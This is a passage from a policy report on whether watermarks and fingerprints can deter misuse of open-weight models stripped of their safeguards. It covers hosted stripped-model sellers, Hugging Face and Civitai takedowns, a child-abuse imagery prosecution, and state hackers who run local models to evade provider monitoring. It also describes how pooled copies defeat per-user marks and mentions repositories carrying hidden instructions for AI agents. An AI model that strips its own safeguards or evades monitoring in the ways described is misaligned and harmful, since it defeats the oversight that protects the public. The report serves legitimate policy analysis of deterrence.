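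The cases also suggest that the kind of evidence affects whether a company confesses. Any programmer could understand the label in Cursor's case, so denying it would have been absurd. The evidence against Huawei was a statistic from an anonymous stranger, which the company could reject without much risk.

### A seller that advertises the tampering

abliteration.ai sells access to stripped models and refers to the stripping in its own name. On its website, titled *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, it offers a version of GLM-5.3 called "Abliterated Large v2". It is aimed at security testers, content moderation teams, researchers and defence contractors. Customers whose software already works with OpenAI's models can switch by changing a web address and a key.

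The company also sells a filter that allows, refuses, rewrites, redacts or escalates each request and sends the reason to the customer's own logs. In the website's demonstration, a security team gets help with attack code and someone who wants to harass a co-worker gets a refusal. However, customers write the rules themselves, and abliteration.ai advertises that it retains no data by default.

As with Venice.ai, proof that this company's models are stripped would surprise nobody. A buyer might still want evidence that the service really runs GLM-5.3, given what Zhang and colleagues found elsewhere. The equality test isn't much use here, because a stripped model should give different answers from the original even if the seller is honest. A fingerprint that survives stripping would work better. It might deter the seller from cheating customers, but not from selling stripped models.

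Tamper evidence could matter more for companies that build products on modified models. Suppose a company builds a homework helper on abliteration.ai's service and tells parents that the model has strong safeguards. Unlike its supplier, this company has something to hide. If an outside tester found GLM's fingerprint and the model then answered a long series of plainly worded harmful requests, schools would have a good reason to cancel their contracts. Tamper evidence can therefore deter a company that makes promises about its model, even if another company removed the safeguards.

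Tamper evidence would do less to deter abliteration.ai's customers. If one of them used the service for fraud, a watermark could identify GLM-5.3 but not the customer. The police would first have to know that the fraudster had used abliteration.ai, and then get payment or account records from the company.

### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face forbids malicious code and content designed to damage computer systems or gain unauthorised access to them, according to *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* on ConductAtlas, an archive of company policies. *Hugging Face Content Policy*, also on ConductAtlas, lists possible sanctions, which include removing content and suspending accounts. The rule on design is hard to apply to a stripped model because someone must decide what the model is designed for. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, says in Stokel-Walker's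 *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) that stripping merely "turns a model into an answering machine".

In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". Its publisher, who uses the name Audnai, kept another stripped GLM-5.3 on the site. In Audnai's own tests, that model refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Audnai also continued to offer an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1. Another publisher advertised a GLM-5.3 derivative as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and said it had produced working keyloggers and ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed one model and left the others, and thousands of stripped models remained on the site.

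Audnai lost one file, and a publisher can avoid that by choosing a less revealing name. Tamper evidence played no part in the removal, since Audnai had stated both the tampering and the purpose. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* sets out a broader test for tools that produce non-consensual sexual images and other prohibited media. GitHub considers how developers configure and market a project, what the documentation contains and which sites it links to. That test is harder to evade than a check on names, but a careful publisher can rewrite the documentation too.

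Hugging Face was more thorough when the files threatened the people who downloaded them. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the security company Malspark found five malicious repositories, two containing a Windows trojan and three containing hidden instructions for AI agents. Hugging Face disabled all five. But on 29 November, Ollama still offered a file with the same hash as one from those repositories, and its page showed 173 downloads. Ollama could have found the copy using evidence that was already public, but only if someone there checked for a match.

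At least four of the five repositories had "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names. People who want models without safeguards therefore have their own use for tamper evidence, because a signature from a publisher they trust would show that nobody had added a trojan.

Hub operators have more to lose than uploaders. On 28 July 2026 AI Forensics published its investigation of image tools on Hugging Face. Seven of the nine most popular tools undressed a woman in response to a plain six-word request (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). Two days later a letter on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) challenged Hugging Face's chief executive over the findings and cited the company's own content policy. The letter said that only 3 per cent of nearly 500 tools showed signs of checking their output. France's high commissioner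 for children referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator and the French police's service for reporting online content (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

AI Forensics did not need to know which models the tools ran or who had modified them, because it could try the tools itself. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, propose that hubs automate such tests. Because people also make explicit images with consent, a tool should fail only if the output shows a nude person who is recognisably the person in the original photograph. A publisher couldn't avoid this test by changing the tool's name, though some might hide the ability behind a password or a special prompt.

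### The models that Civitai banned

Civitai is a site where people share image models. Many uploads are small add-on files that let an existing model generate images of a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake variants, mostly on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. Ninety-six per cent targeted women. These files add an ability instead of removing refusals, but they raise the same question of what happens when a supplier comes under pressure.

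In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people because payment processors didn't want to be associated with the material, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models. The processors didn't need fingerprints to identify the models, because the models' names usually contained the names of the people they depicted. The processors didn't need to win a lawsuit either, because a site that can't take payments may not survive.

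However, volunteers among its users on the messaging service Discord downloaded the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, with uninformative names such as "Test model". They also built a separate website where anyone could look up a deleted model by its old name, old address or file hash and find a link to the new copy.

404 Media found the copies with the help of Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich who had recorded the hashes of the deleted files. The hashes matched because the volunteers had not altered the files. The same hashes also helped people who wanted the models find them. Although the hashes identified the models exactly, nobody has reported any penalty for the people who moved the files. When Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of model addresses for its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*,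 the company removed some of the models, left others, and did not ban the most prolific uploaders.

Civitai was deterred, in other words, and the uploaders moved.

Even so, the move may have reduced the harm. The 5,000 copies were about a tenth of the models Civitai had deleted, although volunteers were still adding more when 404 Media counted. Searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name turned up nothing, so new users first had to learn about the separate website. This would stop some casual users but few determined ones.

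Misuse can also become less visible without becoming less harmful. Shultz (2026) writes in *Who Gets Deepfaked?* that makers of sexual deepfakes moved out of public view after several large sites closed. He checked 5,872 members of European national parliaments and found deepfake pornography depicting, or associated with, one in 14 women and one in 500 men. Rates were no lower in countries with laws specifically against deepfakes, which Shultz blames on weak enforcement. But the comparison doesn't show what the laws achieved, because countries with a worse problem may be more likely to pass them, and old images can stay online after a law takes effect.

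### A before-and-after comparison

The Civitai ban could provide better evidence of deterrence than any of these cases does so far. A researcher would count monthly downloads of the banned models before the ban, then count downloads of the same files on every site where copies appeared. Because demand for image models changes anyway, the researcher would also need a comparison group, such as models of fictional characters that Civitai still allowed:

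share of downloads prevented = 1 − (B₂ ÷ B₁) ÷ (C₂ ÷ C₁)

B₁ and B₂ are monthly downloads of the banned models before and after the ban, and C₁ and C₂ are the same figures for the comparison group. If downloads of banned models fell from 1,000,000 to 240,000 while those in the comparison group rose from 500,000 to 600,000, the estimate would be 1 − 0.24 ÷ 1.2, or 80 per cent. If copies on other sites had brought the total for banned models up to 1,200,000, the estimate would be zero and the ban would only have moved the downloads elsewhere.

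The "before" period would have to end before users heard that a ban was coming, because a rush to save the files would inflate its count. Hash matching would miss slightly altered files, so the researcher would need lineage tests as well. The count would also miss private exchanges and people who already had the file, which would make the ban look more effective than it was.

Downloads can also fall because a file is harder to find, which is denial, so the number of new models would be a better measure of deterrence. If exposure frightens the people who make these files, they should publish fewer models of new people across all sites. If they are only moving to another site, the number should recover once they have settled there.

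If Hugging Face ever banned stripped language models, a researcher could run the same comparison for them, with ordinary fine-tuned models as the comparison group. The researcher would have to identify the stripped models by testing rather than by name.

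## Anonymous users and states

The volunteers who moved Civitai's banned models to Hugging Face faced no consequences, because nobody had connected the files to their names. Anonymity protects many private users of stripped models in the same way. Investigators often do identify the government behind an attack, but they can rarely do much to punish it.

### From a model to a person

Suppose a threatening email contains a perfect watermark, and three million people have a copy of the model that wrote it, a plausible number for a popular model. Police who read the watermark could rule out more than 99.9 per cent of the world's population, but the watermark would not show which of the three million sent the email.

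The watermark becomes useful once they have a short list. Say that they have 20 equally likely suspects, that one in 50 people like them keeps this model at home, and that the writer certainly does. Police search the computer of one suspect, Carl, and find the model. The chance that Carl wrote the email rises from 5 per cent to about 72 per cent:

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.72

This would be a strong lead, but the list would have to come from something other than the watermark, and the real writer may have deleted the model before the search.

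Download records do little to identify a model's users. Anyone can download most open-weight models from Hugging Face without an account, so the site can log little more than an internet address and a time, and a user can hide the address with a privacy service. Copies shared through other sites, file-sharing networks or memory sticks never appear in those logs.

### Individually marked copies and identity checks

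A developer could narrow the search by giving every downloader a slightly different file. It would choose some places in the weights and encode a 0 or a 1 in each by slightly changing the parameters there. Twenty-two places allow about 4.2 million patterns, enough to give three million downloaders one each. If a stripped copy turned up later, the developer would read its pattern and look up who had received that pattern.

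Two downloaders can defeat such a short code by comparing their files. They will see where the copies differ, and by mixing the values they can make a pattern that belongs to nobody or to an innocent third person. In 2003 the mathematician Gábor Tardos published a code that resists this, with a length of

m = 100 × c² × ln(1/ε)

Here c is the largest number of people who pool their copies, and ε is the chance of accusing any particular innocent person. The code needs about 50,000 positions to withstand five people pooling their copies while keeping the chance of accusing anyone innocent among three million downloaders below 1 per cent. A model with billions of parameters has room for that. But Tardos assumed that people who pool their copies can change only the positions where those copies differ, and someone who fine-tunes a model can change nearly all of its weights at once.

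The developer also needs to know who received each pattern. Meta has asked people who download Llama models for their name, date of birth, country and employer, but not for proof. A developer could require a passport. That would deter some criminals from downloading directly, but also some researchers and people in countries where using a foreign AI model is risky.

One leak is enough to undo both measures. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for it. About a week later someone posted the files on the message board 4chan, where people could get them without applying. In January 2024 a model called miqu-1-70b appeared on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, said an employee of an early customer had leaked a watermarked version of one of Mistral's older models. He didn't say whether the watermark had helped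 to trace the leak. Even if it did, the watermark could identify only the customer who received the file, and the model remained publicly available.

After a leak, individual marks can also mislead investigators. Every copy of the leaked file has the leaker's pattern in it. If someone uses a copy for fraud two years later, the pattern will lead investigators to the leaker, who may not know the fraudster.

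Many leading models wouldn't need to be leaked, because their MIT or Apache licences let any downloader pass the files on. Marking each recipient's copy makes more sense before publication. Partners like those who tested GLM-5.3 before its release have contracts and reputations to protect, so they would have a good reason not to leak a copy that could be traced to them.

Governments have shown more interest in restricting suppliers than in identifying downloaders. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) described American plans to put Chinese technology companies on a trade blacklist and Chinese plans to restrict exports of AI technology. Neither measure would let an investigator identify who had downloaded a model.

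### How police found Steven Anderegg

Steven Anderegg, a software engineer from Wisconsin, is a rare example of a private user whose case has reached the courts. Prosecutors say he used Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, to make thousands of realistic sexual images of young children, and sent some to a 15-year-old boy (U.S. Department of Justice, *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors*). According to the appeal court's opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the government says he ran the model privately on his own laptop and had modified it with components that let it produce sexual anatomy.

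Police found Anderegg through his Instagram account, not through the model. In October 2023 Meta reported the account to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports in the United States, because its user had sent images to a minor. Meta noted that the images looked computer-generated. In the same conversation, the user had explained that he made them by typing descriptions into Stable Diffusion. Police linked the account to Anderegg, obtained a warrant and searched his home and devices.

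A mark in the model would have added almost nothing, because it could only have identified the program to police, and the messages already named it. Stable Diffusion's developers published a script that adds an invisible watermark to each picture, but a user can delete the line that adds it. The case began because the images passed through a company that checks for abuse and reports it. Police would probably never have heard of the images if they had stayed on the laptop.

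The courts have since limited what prosecutors can do about images that stay at home. On 25 August 2026 the federal appeal court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin upheld the dismissal of the charge of possession. It relied on two Supreme Court decisions, *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protects the possession of obscene material in one's own home, and *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), which rejected the government's main arguments for banning abuse images made without real children. The judges had misgivings about applying such old decisions to modern image models but said they were not free to depart from them. Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026) reports that one judge suggested in a concurring opinion that courts would benefit from new Supreme Court guidance.

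Prosecutors can still charge people with producing the images, distributing them or sending them to a minor. Someone in those three states who makes such images and shows them to nobody may still face a charge of production, but not one of possession, which is an offence in Britain.

Under the American rule, a watermark could even help the accused. The Supreme Court held in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) that states may punish people for possessing sexual images of real children at home. A defendant could offer a watermark as evidence that a model made the pictures and that no child was involved. The watermark wouldn't be conclusive, because a model can also alter a photograph of a real child, and the 2002 decision did not rule on such images.

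Two other cases followed a similar route. Adam Blocker is serving ten years for child pornography offences. He was caught after Dropbox, the online storage company, told NCMEC about files on its servers, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *7th Circuit Cases for May and June* (2026). He argued that the report amounted to an unlawful government search. The Seventh Circuit rejected his challenge, relying partly on Dropbox's terms of service, according to Bloomberg Law's *Dropbox Fine Print Consent Dooms Child Porn Conviction Challenge* (2026). The case as reported did not involve AI, but the files were found because he kept them on another company's computers. In February 2025 Europol announced 25 arrests in an operation against AI-generated abuse images. The main suspect, a Dane, had run a website where people paid a small sum for a password. Investigators started with this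 supplier and then pursued his customers.

A seized computer can reveal both which model a person used and what they asked it for, and no fingerprint can show the latter. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes how the security team Cisco Talos collected logs of attackers' requests to AI models from the attackers' own machines, where coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor had saved them. These tools mostly rely on hosted models, but programs that run a model locally can save conversations too. A careful user can delete such logs, and police need a reason to look for them.

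### Criminal services that promise privacy

Criminals who buy a private AI tool don't always get one. Xanthorox, a toolkit for writing malware and phishing messages, was sold in underground markets as a custom-built, self-hosted private AI. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, reported in February 2026 that it ran on several commercial products, including Google's own Gemini. The sellers had connected these products using free open-source software. Google then disabled the accounts and projects behind it.

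Buyers who believed that no outsider could see their requests had therefore been sending at least some of them to Google. Google did not need a watermark to act. A fingerprint would have been more useful to the buyers, who could have used it to find out that the seller was lying.

Another service did use an open-weight model. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) covers research by the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University on the leaked source code of a "hacker AI". The service was an ordinary Mistral model instructed to play an AI without limits. Its advertised virus generator and automatic network scanner didn't exist, and it mostly summarised public articles on security. Of more than 4,000 registered users, about 200 had paid.

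Mistral couldn't have seen any of this in its own records, since the sellers didn't need its servers. The researchers identified the model from the leaked code, and the service may have been running an intact copy. Customers of such a service are probably in more danger from the seller's poor security than from a mark in the model, since a leak that exposes the service's code and how many customers it has could also reveal who they are.

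Many skilled attackers choose commercial models even though the provider can watch them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes how they try to hide. One group linked to China tried a script that automatically registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Another used relay software that pools accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it harder to tell who sent each request. These groups would have little reason to go to this trouble if they thought open-weight models on their own machines were just as good.

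That preference may not last. Positive Technologies and ITMO estimate that open-weight models now perform about as well as closed ones on hacking tasks. Biasini describes an attacker who gave up on a model that refused and completed the task with an uncensored one.

The provider can learn a great deal in the meantime. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025) describes an Iranian state group that asked Gemini for help with a script and pasted in the address of its control server and the encryption key. Google used these to disrupt the group's wider campaign. If the group had asked a model on its own computer, it would have disclosed nothing, even if the model contained tamper-evident marks.

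### ChatBIT

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers published a paper on ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. They built it by fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's army. Reuters reported on the paper in November 2024.

Meta's terms forbid military use. The company said that any use of its models by China's army was unauthorised, and that one outdated version of Llama was irrelevant when China was investing so heavily in AI. Meta is not known to have taken legal action over any such use. A few days after its statement, it made an exception to the ban, announcing that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. An opinion column in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, has since treated the Chinese military's use of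 American open-source models as an established fact.

This case is a nearly ideal test of what evidence alone can do. The researchers had published everything that a fingerprint or a lineage test could have shown, along with their names and employers. They had also broken a stated rule, though Meta might have struggled to enforce it anywhere, especially in China. No penalty followed, and the researchers probably didn't expect one, or they would have left Llama out of the paper. Perfect tracing of Llama would therefore not have deterred them. Tracing might still have mattered to Meta or the American government if the army had used the model in secret, because they would have learned of it.

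### UNC6508

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used its Claude model in attacks on about thirty organisations. Anthropic saw the activity on its own service and closed the accounts. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the campaign was discovered only because the hackers had used a proprietary model.

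UNC6508, another group with suspected links to China, seems to have avoided that mistake. Google reported in September 2026 that it suspected the group of installing open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) notes that this kept the group's requests away from commercial providers' monitoring. The group also used its victims' computing power. Victims of the wider campaign included academic, medical and military research institutions.

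Google linked the AI activity to a group it had already tracked through the group's malware and other break-ins. According to CyberScoop, the group broke into a medical research university in September 2023, stole passwords and communications, and stayed until investigators discovered it in November 2025. Public accounts don't identify the model or any mark that helped to find it.

In this case the hardware belonged to the victim, so the use wasn't fully private. The university's staff could in principle have found the model file and identified the model by comparing its hash with published ones, but they would have had to notice the intruders first. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, gives the more practical advice to investigate any unexplained use of graphics processors, because research networks are so busy that a stolen workload can pass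 for a legitimate one. Running a large model takes a lot of computing power whether or not anyone has marked the model.

Investigators often can't identify the model used in an attack. In July 2026 attackers ran up to eight AI agents for four days against Taiwanese government systems and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. Lee (2026) reports in *Dark models* that Dream, the Israeli security company that analysed the attack, couldn't determine which model they had used. The attackers had got round its safeguards by calling the operation an authorised security test, so they may not have removed the safeguards, in which case tamper evidence would have had nothing to reveal. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the American government has no systematic way even to tell whether new AI capabilities were behind an attack.

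### Whether naming state hackers has deterred them

For more than a decade, governments have publicly accused other states of hacking and charged individual officers. This is the closest precedent for using tamper evidence against a state. If indictments that identify people don't deter states, marks that identify only a model are unlikely to.

The best evidence that criminal charges deter state hacking comes from China. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, and in September 2015 the two countries agreed not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had been falling since the middle of 2014. That timing fits the charges, but China was also reorganising its army, and FireEye listed this among the possible causes along with American pressure. The figures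 would also have fallen if the groups had only become better at hiding.

The improvement didn't last in any case. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits.

Exposure has had clearer effects on contractors. In 2017 an anonymous group of investigators linked the hackers known as APT3 to Boyusec, a company in Guangzhou, and that November the United States charged three men connected with the company. The security company Symantec later reported that APT3 seemed to have stopped work in mid-2017. Some of its tools were still being used in attacks in late 2018, so its members had either moved elsewhere or passed the tools on. A criminal charge can also lead to arrest abroad. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei at a Milan airport on an American warrant that accused him of hacking for China's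 Ministry of State Security.

The evidence against deterrence is at least as strong. In July 2018 the United States charged twelve Russian military intelligence officers over the hacking of the 2016 presidential election, several of them from the unit behind the group APT28. Seven years later Google caught APT28 using new malware against Ukraine. A contractor that the FBI calls QTFY ran scanning and relay services used against American targets from May 2018 to June 2026. The United States repeatedly charged other Chinese hackers during those years. QTFY's clients included the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army, Lee writes. In August 2026 the American authorities seized its internet domains, which made attacks harder instead of only assigning blame for them.

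Criminals face a different risk. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (August 2026)* (2026) reports that, the same month, Australian authorities arrested two alleged members of TeamPCP, a criminal group that had planted malicious code in widely used AI software. For the hackers linked to China, the brief instead reported disruption of their infrastructure. A state can keep its officers at home and go on paying them, which a criminal gang usually can't.

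Naming states may still have had some effect. Nobody can observe the attacks that governments decided against, and a state may avoid the most destructive attacks because it expects to be blamed, yet continue to spy. Charges also serve other purposes, such as warning victims and justifying sanctions. But the record gives little reason to expect that better evidence will make a state stop spying. Lee cites figures from Taiwan's National Security Bureau, which counted 2.4 million attempted intrusions a day into government networks in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025. Attempts are a crude measure, since one automated scan can produce thousands, but these figures hardly suggest restraint.

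### What a model can reveal about a state

Investigators can recognise state groups by their servers, malware, targets and mistakes without knowing which AI model they use. The Taiwanese company TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since handing routine work to AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. TeamT5's researchers knew which groups they were watching, but OODA Loop's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* reports that they couldn't always tell which models the groups used.

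A model's country of origin can also mislead investigators about who used it. The APT28 malware in Ukraine used Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, to write its commands. An investigator who knew only the model might have suspected China, but the users were Russian. A group that expected investigators to look for marks could deliberately choose a rival's model.

The model was not run in private either, because the malware sent its requests to Hugging Face's hosted service, probably with stolen access keys. The malware's code also contained the model's name. Hugging Face could have logs of the requests, but a stolen key would lead investigators first to its owner. If the group ran the model on its own server, Hugging Face would not have even those logs.

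AI may also weaken older methods of attribution. Lawfare describes SilkParasite, an espionage group that uses AI to develop and test its own tools. The group regularly changes its servers, encryption material and file names between operations, which makes its attacks harder to link. If investigators can no longer link attacks, they can't build the kind of case that led to the earlier indictments.

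Tamper evidence might help a little here. Suppose a group fine-tunes its own version of Qwen and uses it for every operation. If that version's output had recognisable patterns, investigators could use them to link two attacks even when the servers and file names had changed. They would need enough text or source code from each attack, and the patterns would have to differ from those of ordinary Qwen, which anyone can use. No developer would have to plant a mark, because the method would rely on the group's own modifications. However, linking the attacks would not reveal who carried them out, and a group that learned of the method could switch models between operations.

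Exposure can most easily hurt the staff of contractors such as Boyusec and QTFY, who may want to travel, change jobs or work for foreign clients. But investigators must first identify them, and a copy of a public model doesn't show who downloaded it, because everyone gets the same model.

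## Deterring offences that are seldom detected

Someone who runs a stripped model at home has little reason to expect that anyone will identify them. A rare penalty could still deter them if it were severe enough. Whether this is realistic depends on how people weigh the chance of a penalty against its severity.

### Chance and severity

The economist Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated offending as a choice like any other. In its simplest form, his rule is that a person holds back when

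p × f > g

Here p is the chance of a sanction, f is what the sanction would cost the offender, and g is the gain from the offence. If a fraud earns $1,000 and leads to a sanction one time in 100, the sanction must cost the offender more than $100,000 for the fraud to lose money on average.

Under this rule, doubling the penalty exactly makes up for halving the chance of a sanction. But offenders cannot lose more than they have, and if the chance fell to one in a million, the sanction for the same fraud would have to cost more than $1 billion. The rule also assumes that offenders are indifferent to risk. Becker noted that people who enjoy risk respond more to a higher chance of punishment than to an equal percentage increase in its severity.

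Criminologists have found that the chance of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment in practice too. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice's summary of a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". One reason is that criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes. Nagin later refined the point in *Deterrence*, concluding that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of the consequences. Apprehension covers the first three of the five conditions for a penalty set out earlier.

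Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks the speed of punishment between its likelihood and its severity as a deterrent. Tamper evidence may do badly on speed too, because an investigator might come across a marked text months after someone wrote it. Tyler adds that people's estimates of risk often, but not always, affect how much they break rules. Most of the research concerns ordinary crimes such as theft and drink-driving, and nobody seems to have measured how people who misuse AI models respond to risk.

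Paternoster and Iovanni discuss Grasmick and Bryjak's hypothesis that severe penalties deter only when punishment is likely enough to be a credible threat. If so, heavier penalties would influence a company that expects exposure but have almost no effect on someone who does not.

### An example with invented numbers

Becker's rule uses the overall probability of a sanction, which we calculate by multiplying the probabilities of the five conditions. Each number below is the probability that a condition holds if all the earlier ones do. We invented the numbers to show how the probabilities combine. They are not estimates of real risk.

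| | Reputable firm | Hosted seller | Anonymous offline user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone sees the model or its output | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.001 |
| 2. They recognise a modified model | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3. Someone identifies who is responsible | 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 4. The conduct broke a rule | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5. Someone imposes a cost | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a sanction | 0.58 | 0.097 | 0.00000225 |
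| Loss if it happens | $50 million | $2 million | $200,000 |
| Expected loss | About $29 million | About $194,000 | 45 cents |

Secretly removing a model's safeguards would be worthwhile for the firm only if it gained more than $29 million, and few firms could gain that much. The seller's expected loss is much lower, partly because many people who sell stripped models break no clear rule. If the seller earned $500,000 from the model, it would carry on even with perfect recognition, which would raise its expected loss only to $243,000. A new law that raised the chance in condition 4 from 0.3 to 0.9 would make the seller stop, because its expected loss would rise to about $583,000.

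For the offline user, doubling the accuracy of recognition from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the expected loss from 45 cents to 90 cents, and perfect recognition raises it to $1.50. Even if conditions 2 to 5 were all certain, the expected loss would be only $200, because just one act of misuse in a thousand leaves anything an outsider could see. At the original accuracy of 0.3, the penalty would have to be about $444 million for the expected loss to match a gain of $1,000.

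The offline result would hold even if all five chances were twice as high, because the expected loss would still be only $14.40. Repeated misuse doesn't change the comparison either, because someone who misuses the model 10,000 times has about a 2 per cent chance of a sanction but also collects the gain 10,000 times.

If the same user releases the model's output, so that someone is certain to see it, the expected loss rises a thousandfold to $450, which is still too little to deter a profitable fraud. Recognising the model every time would raise the loss to $1,500, while identifying the user every time would raise it to $9,000. Better ways of identifying people would therefore deter this user more than better ways of recognising models.

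The example includes only the penalties that depend on someone recognising the model. A fraudster could also be caught through bank records, but that risk exists with or without tamper evidence.

### Bluffing and overestimated risk

Becker's rule depends on how likely people think a sanction is, which may be far from the real chance. If the offline user believes the chance is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $200 instead of 45 cents. If they believe it is one in 20, the expected loss is $10,000, and many users would hold back.

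According to *Arrested Development*, deterrence policy usually assumes that people's beliefs about risk follow the real risk. The paper suggests that these beliefs may partly be intuitive judgements shaped by mental shortcuts. If so, better detection might not change them.

A developer could exploit such misjudgements by announcing that all its models contain hidden marks when they don't. This bluff would be hard to disprove, because failing to find a secret mark doesn't show that there isn't one. But it wouldn't deter users who realise that a mark is useless to someone who never sees the model or its output. A person who misuses a model for a year without consequences also has good reason to lower their estimate of the risk.

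Bluffing also has drawbacks for the developer. It might frighten honest users, such as a journalist with confidential documents or a patient with an embarrassing question, more than it frightens fraudsters. If people discovered the bluff, they would also be less likely to believe the developer when it really did mark a model.

Publicity about real cases is more honest and its effect may last longer, but offenders can also learn from it how to avoid detection. Anyone who reads that police found Steven Anderegg through his Instagram account can infer that he might have escaped notice by keeping his images at home.

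### When the culprit is uncertain

The example above ignores the possibility of punishing the wrong person. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, built a mathematical model of this problem, mainly with cyberattacks in mind. It works as follows:

1. One of several possible attackers may get an opportunity to attack, and decides whether to take it.
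2. The defender receives an unreliable clue. It may miss a real attack, suggest an attack that never happened, or point to the wrong attacker.
3. The defender combines the clue with what it knows about each suspect's habits, and retaliates against a suspect only if it is confident enough of their guilt.
4. An attacker goes ahead if the gain is larger than the expected cost of the extra retaliation that attacking would bring.

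Suspects can hide behind each other in this model. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others attack more as well. Baliga and colleagues give the example of the 2018 Winter Olympics, when American authorities say Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses for an attack. The Chinese AI model in APT28's malware could have given its Russian users similar cover.

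Most improvements in detection strengthen deterrence. Reducing false alarms always helps, and so does detecting more attacks if the defender can still tell the suspects apart equally well. But Baliga and colleagues found two kinds of improvement that can weaken deterrence.

One is the pursuit of too much certainty. Suppose there is one suspect, whose gain from attacking is a third of the cost of suffering retaliation. The defender receives a warning after three quarters of attacks, but also a quarter of the time when there was no attack. It retaliates only if it is at least half sure. If the suspect attacks with probability a, then after a warning the probability of guilt is

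3a ÷ (1 + 2a)

The suspect's behaviour settles at a = 1/4, where this equals one half. If the suspect attacked less often, the defender would ignore warnings, making attacks safe. With more frequent attacks, the defender would always retaliate, and attacking would no longer be worthwhile.

Now suppose the defender learns to recognise a snippet of code that proves guilt, but finds it in only a quarter of attacks. Another half of attacks produce an ordinary warning without the snippet. The probability of guilt after such a warning falls to

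2a ÷ (1 + a)

This equals one half at a = 1/3, so the suspect now attacks more often. The defender has strictly better information than before, but the missing snippet makes it doubt warnings it used to act on.

A watermark that only sometimes survives could weaken deterrence. A platform that used to close accounts on strong suspicion might start waiting for the watermark as proof. Users who had removed it would then be less likely to lose their accounts than before the platform had a detector.

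The other kind of improvement reveals more attacks but makes it harder to tell who was responsible. In Baliga and colleagues' example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks. Israel attacks at four out of five opportunities and Saudi Arabia at half of them. Iran then learns to detect the attacks it was missing, but they look like Saudi ones. It can no longer be sure enough to punish either country, so both attack at every opportunity.

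A mark that every copy of a popular model shares could cause similar confusion. Investigators might link scams to one gang partly because its messages carry a rare model's watermark. If many other fraudsters then adopt the model, a better detector will find more scams, but the watermark will be weaker evidence of who sent them.

These examples show that better evidence can weaken deterrence, but they don't show how often it does. The model also assumes that attackers know how good the defender's detection is. The model fits disputes between a few states or companies better than anonymous private use, where there may be millions of suspects and the defender can rarely be confident that any one of them is responsible.

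*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019) recommends aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it isn't. A site that hosts models could follow this advice by announcing that it will close an account when a comparison of weights proves a violation, but will treat a watermark in a text only as a reason to investigate. Known publishers would then risk losing their accounts, and the site would not punish people on weak evidence.

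### Taggants in explosives

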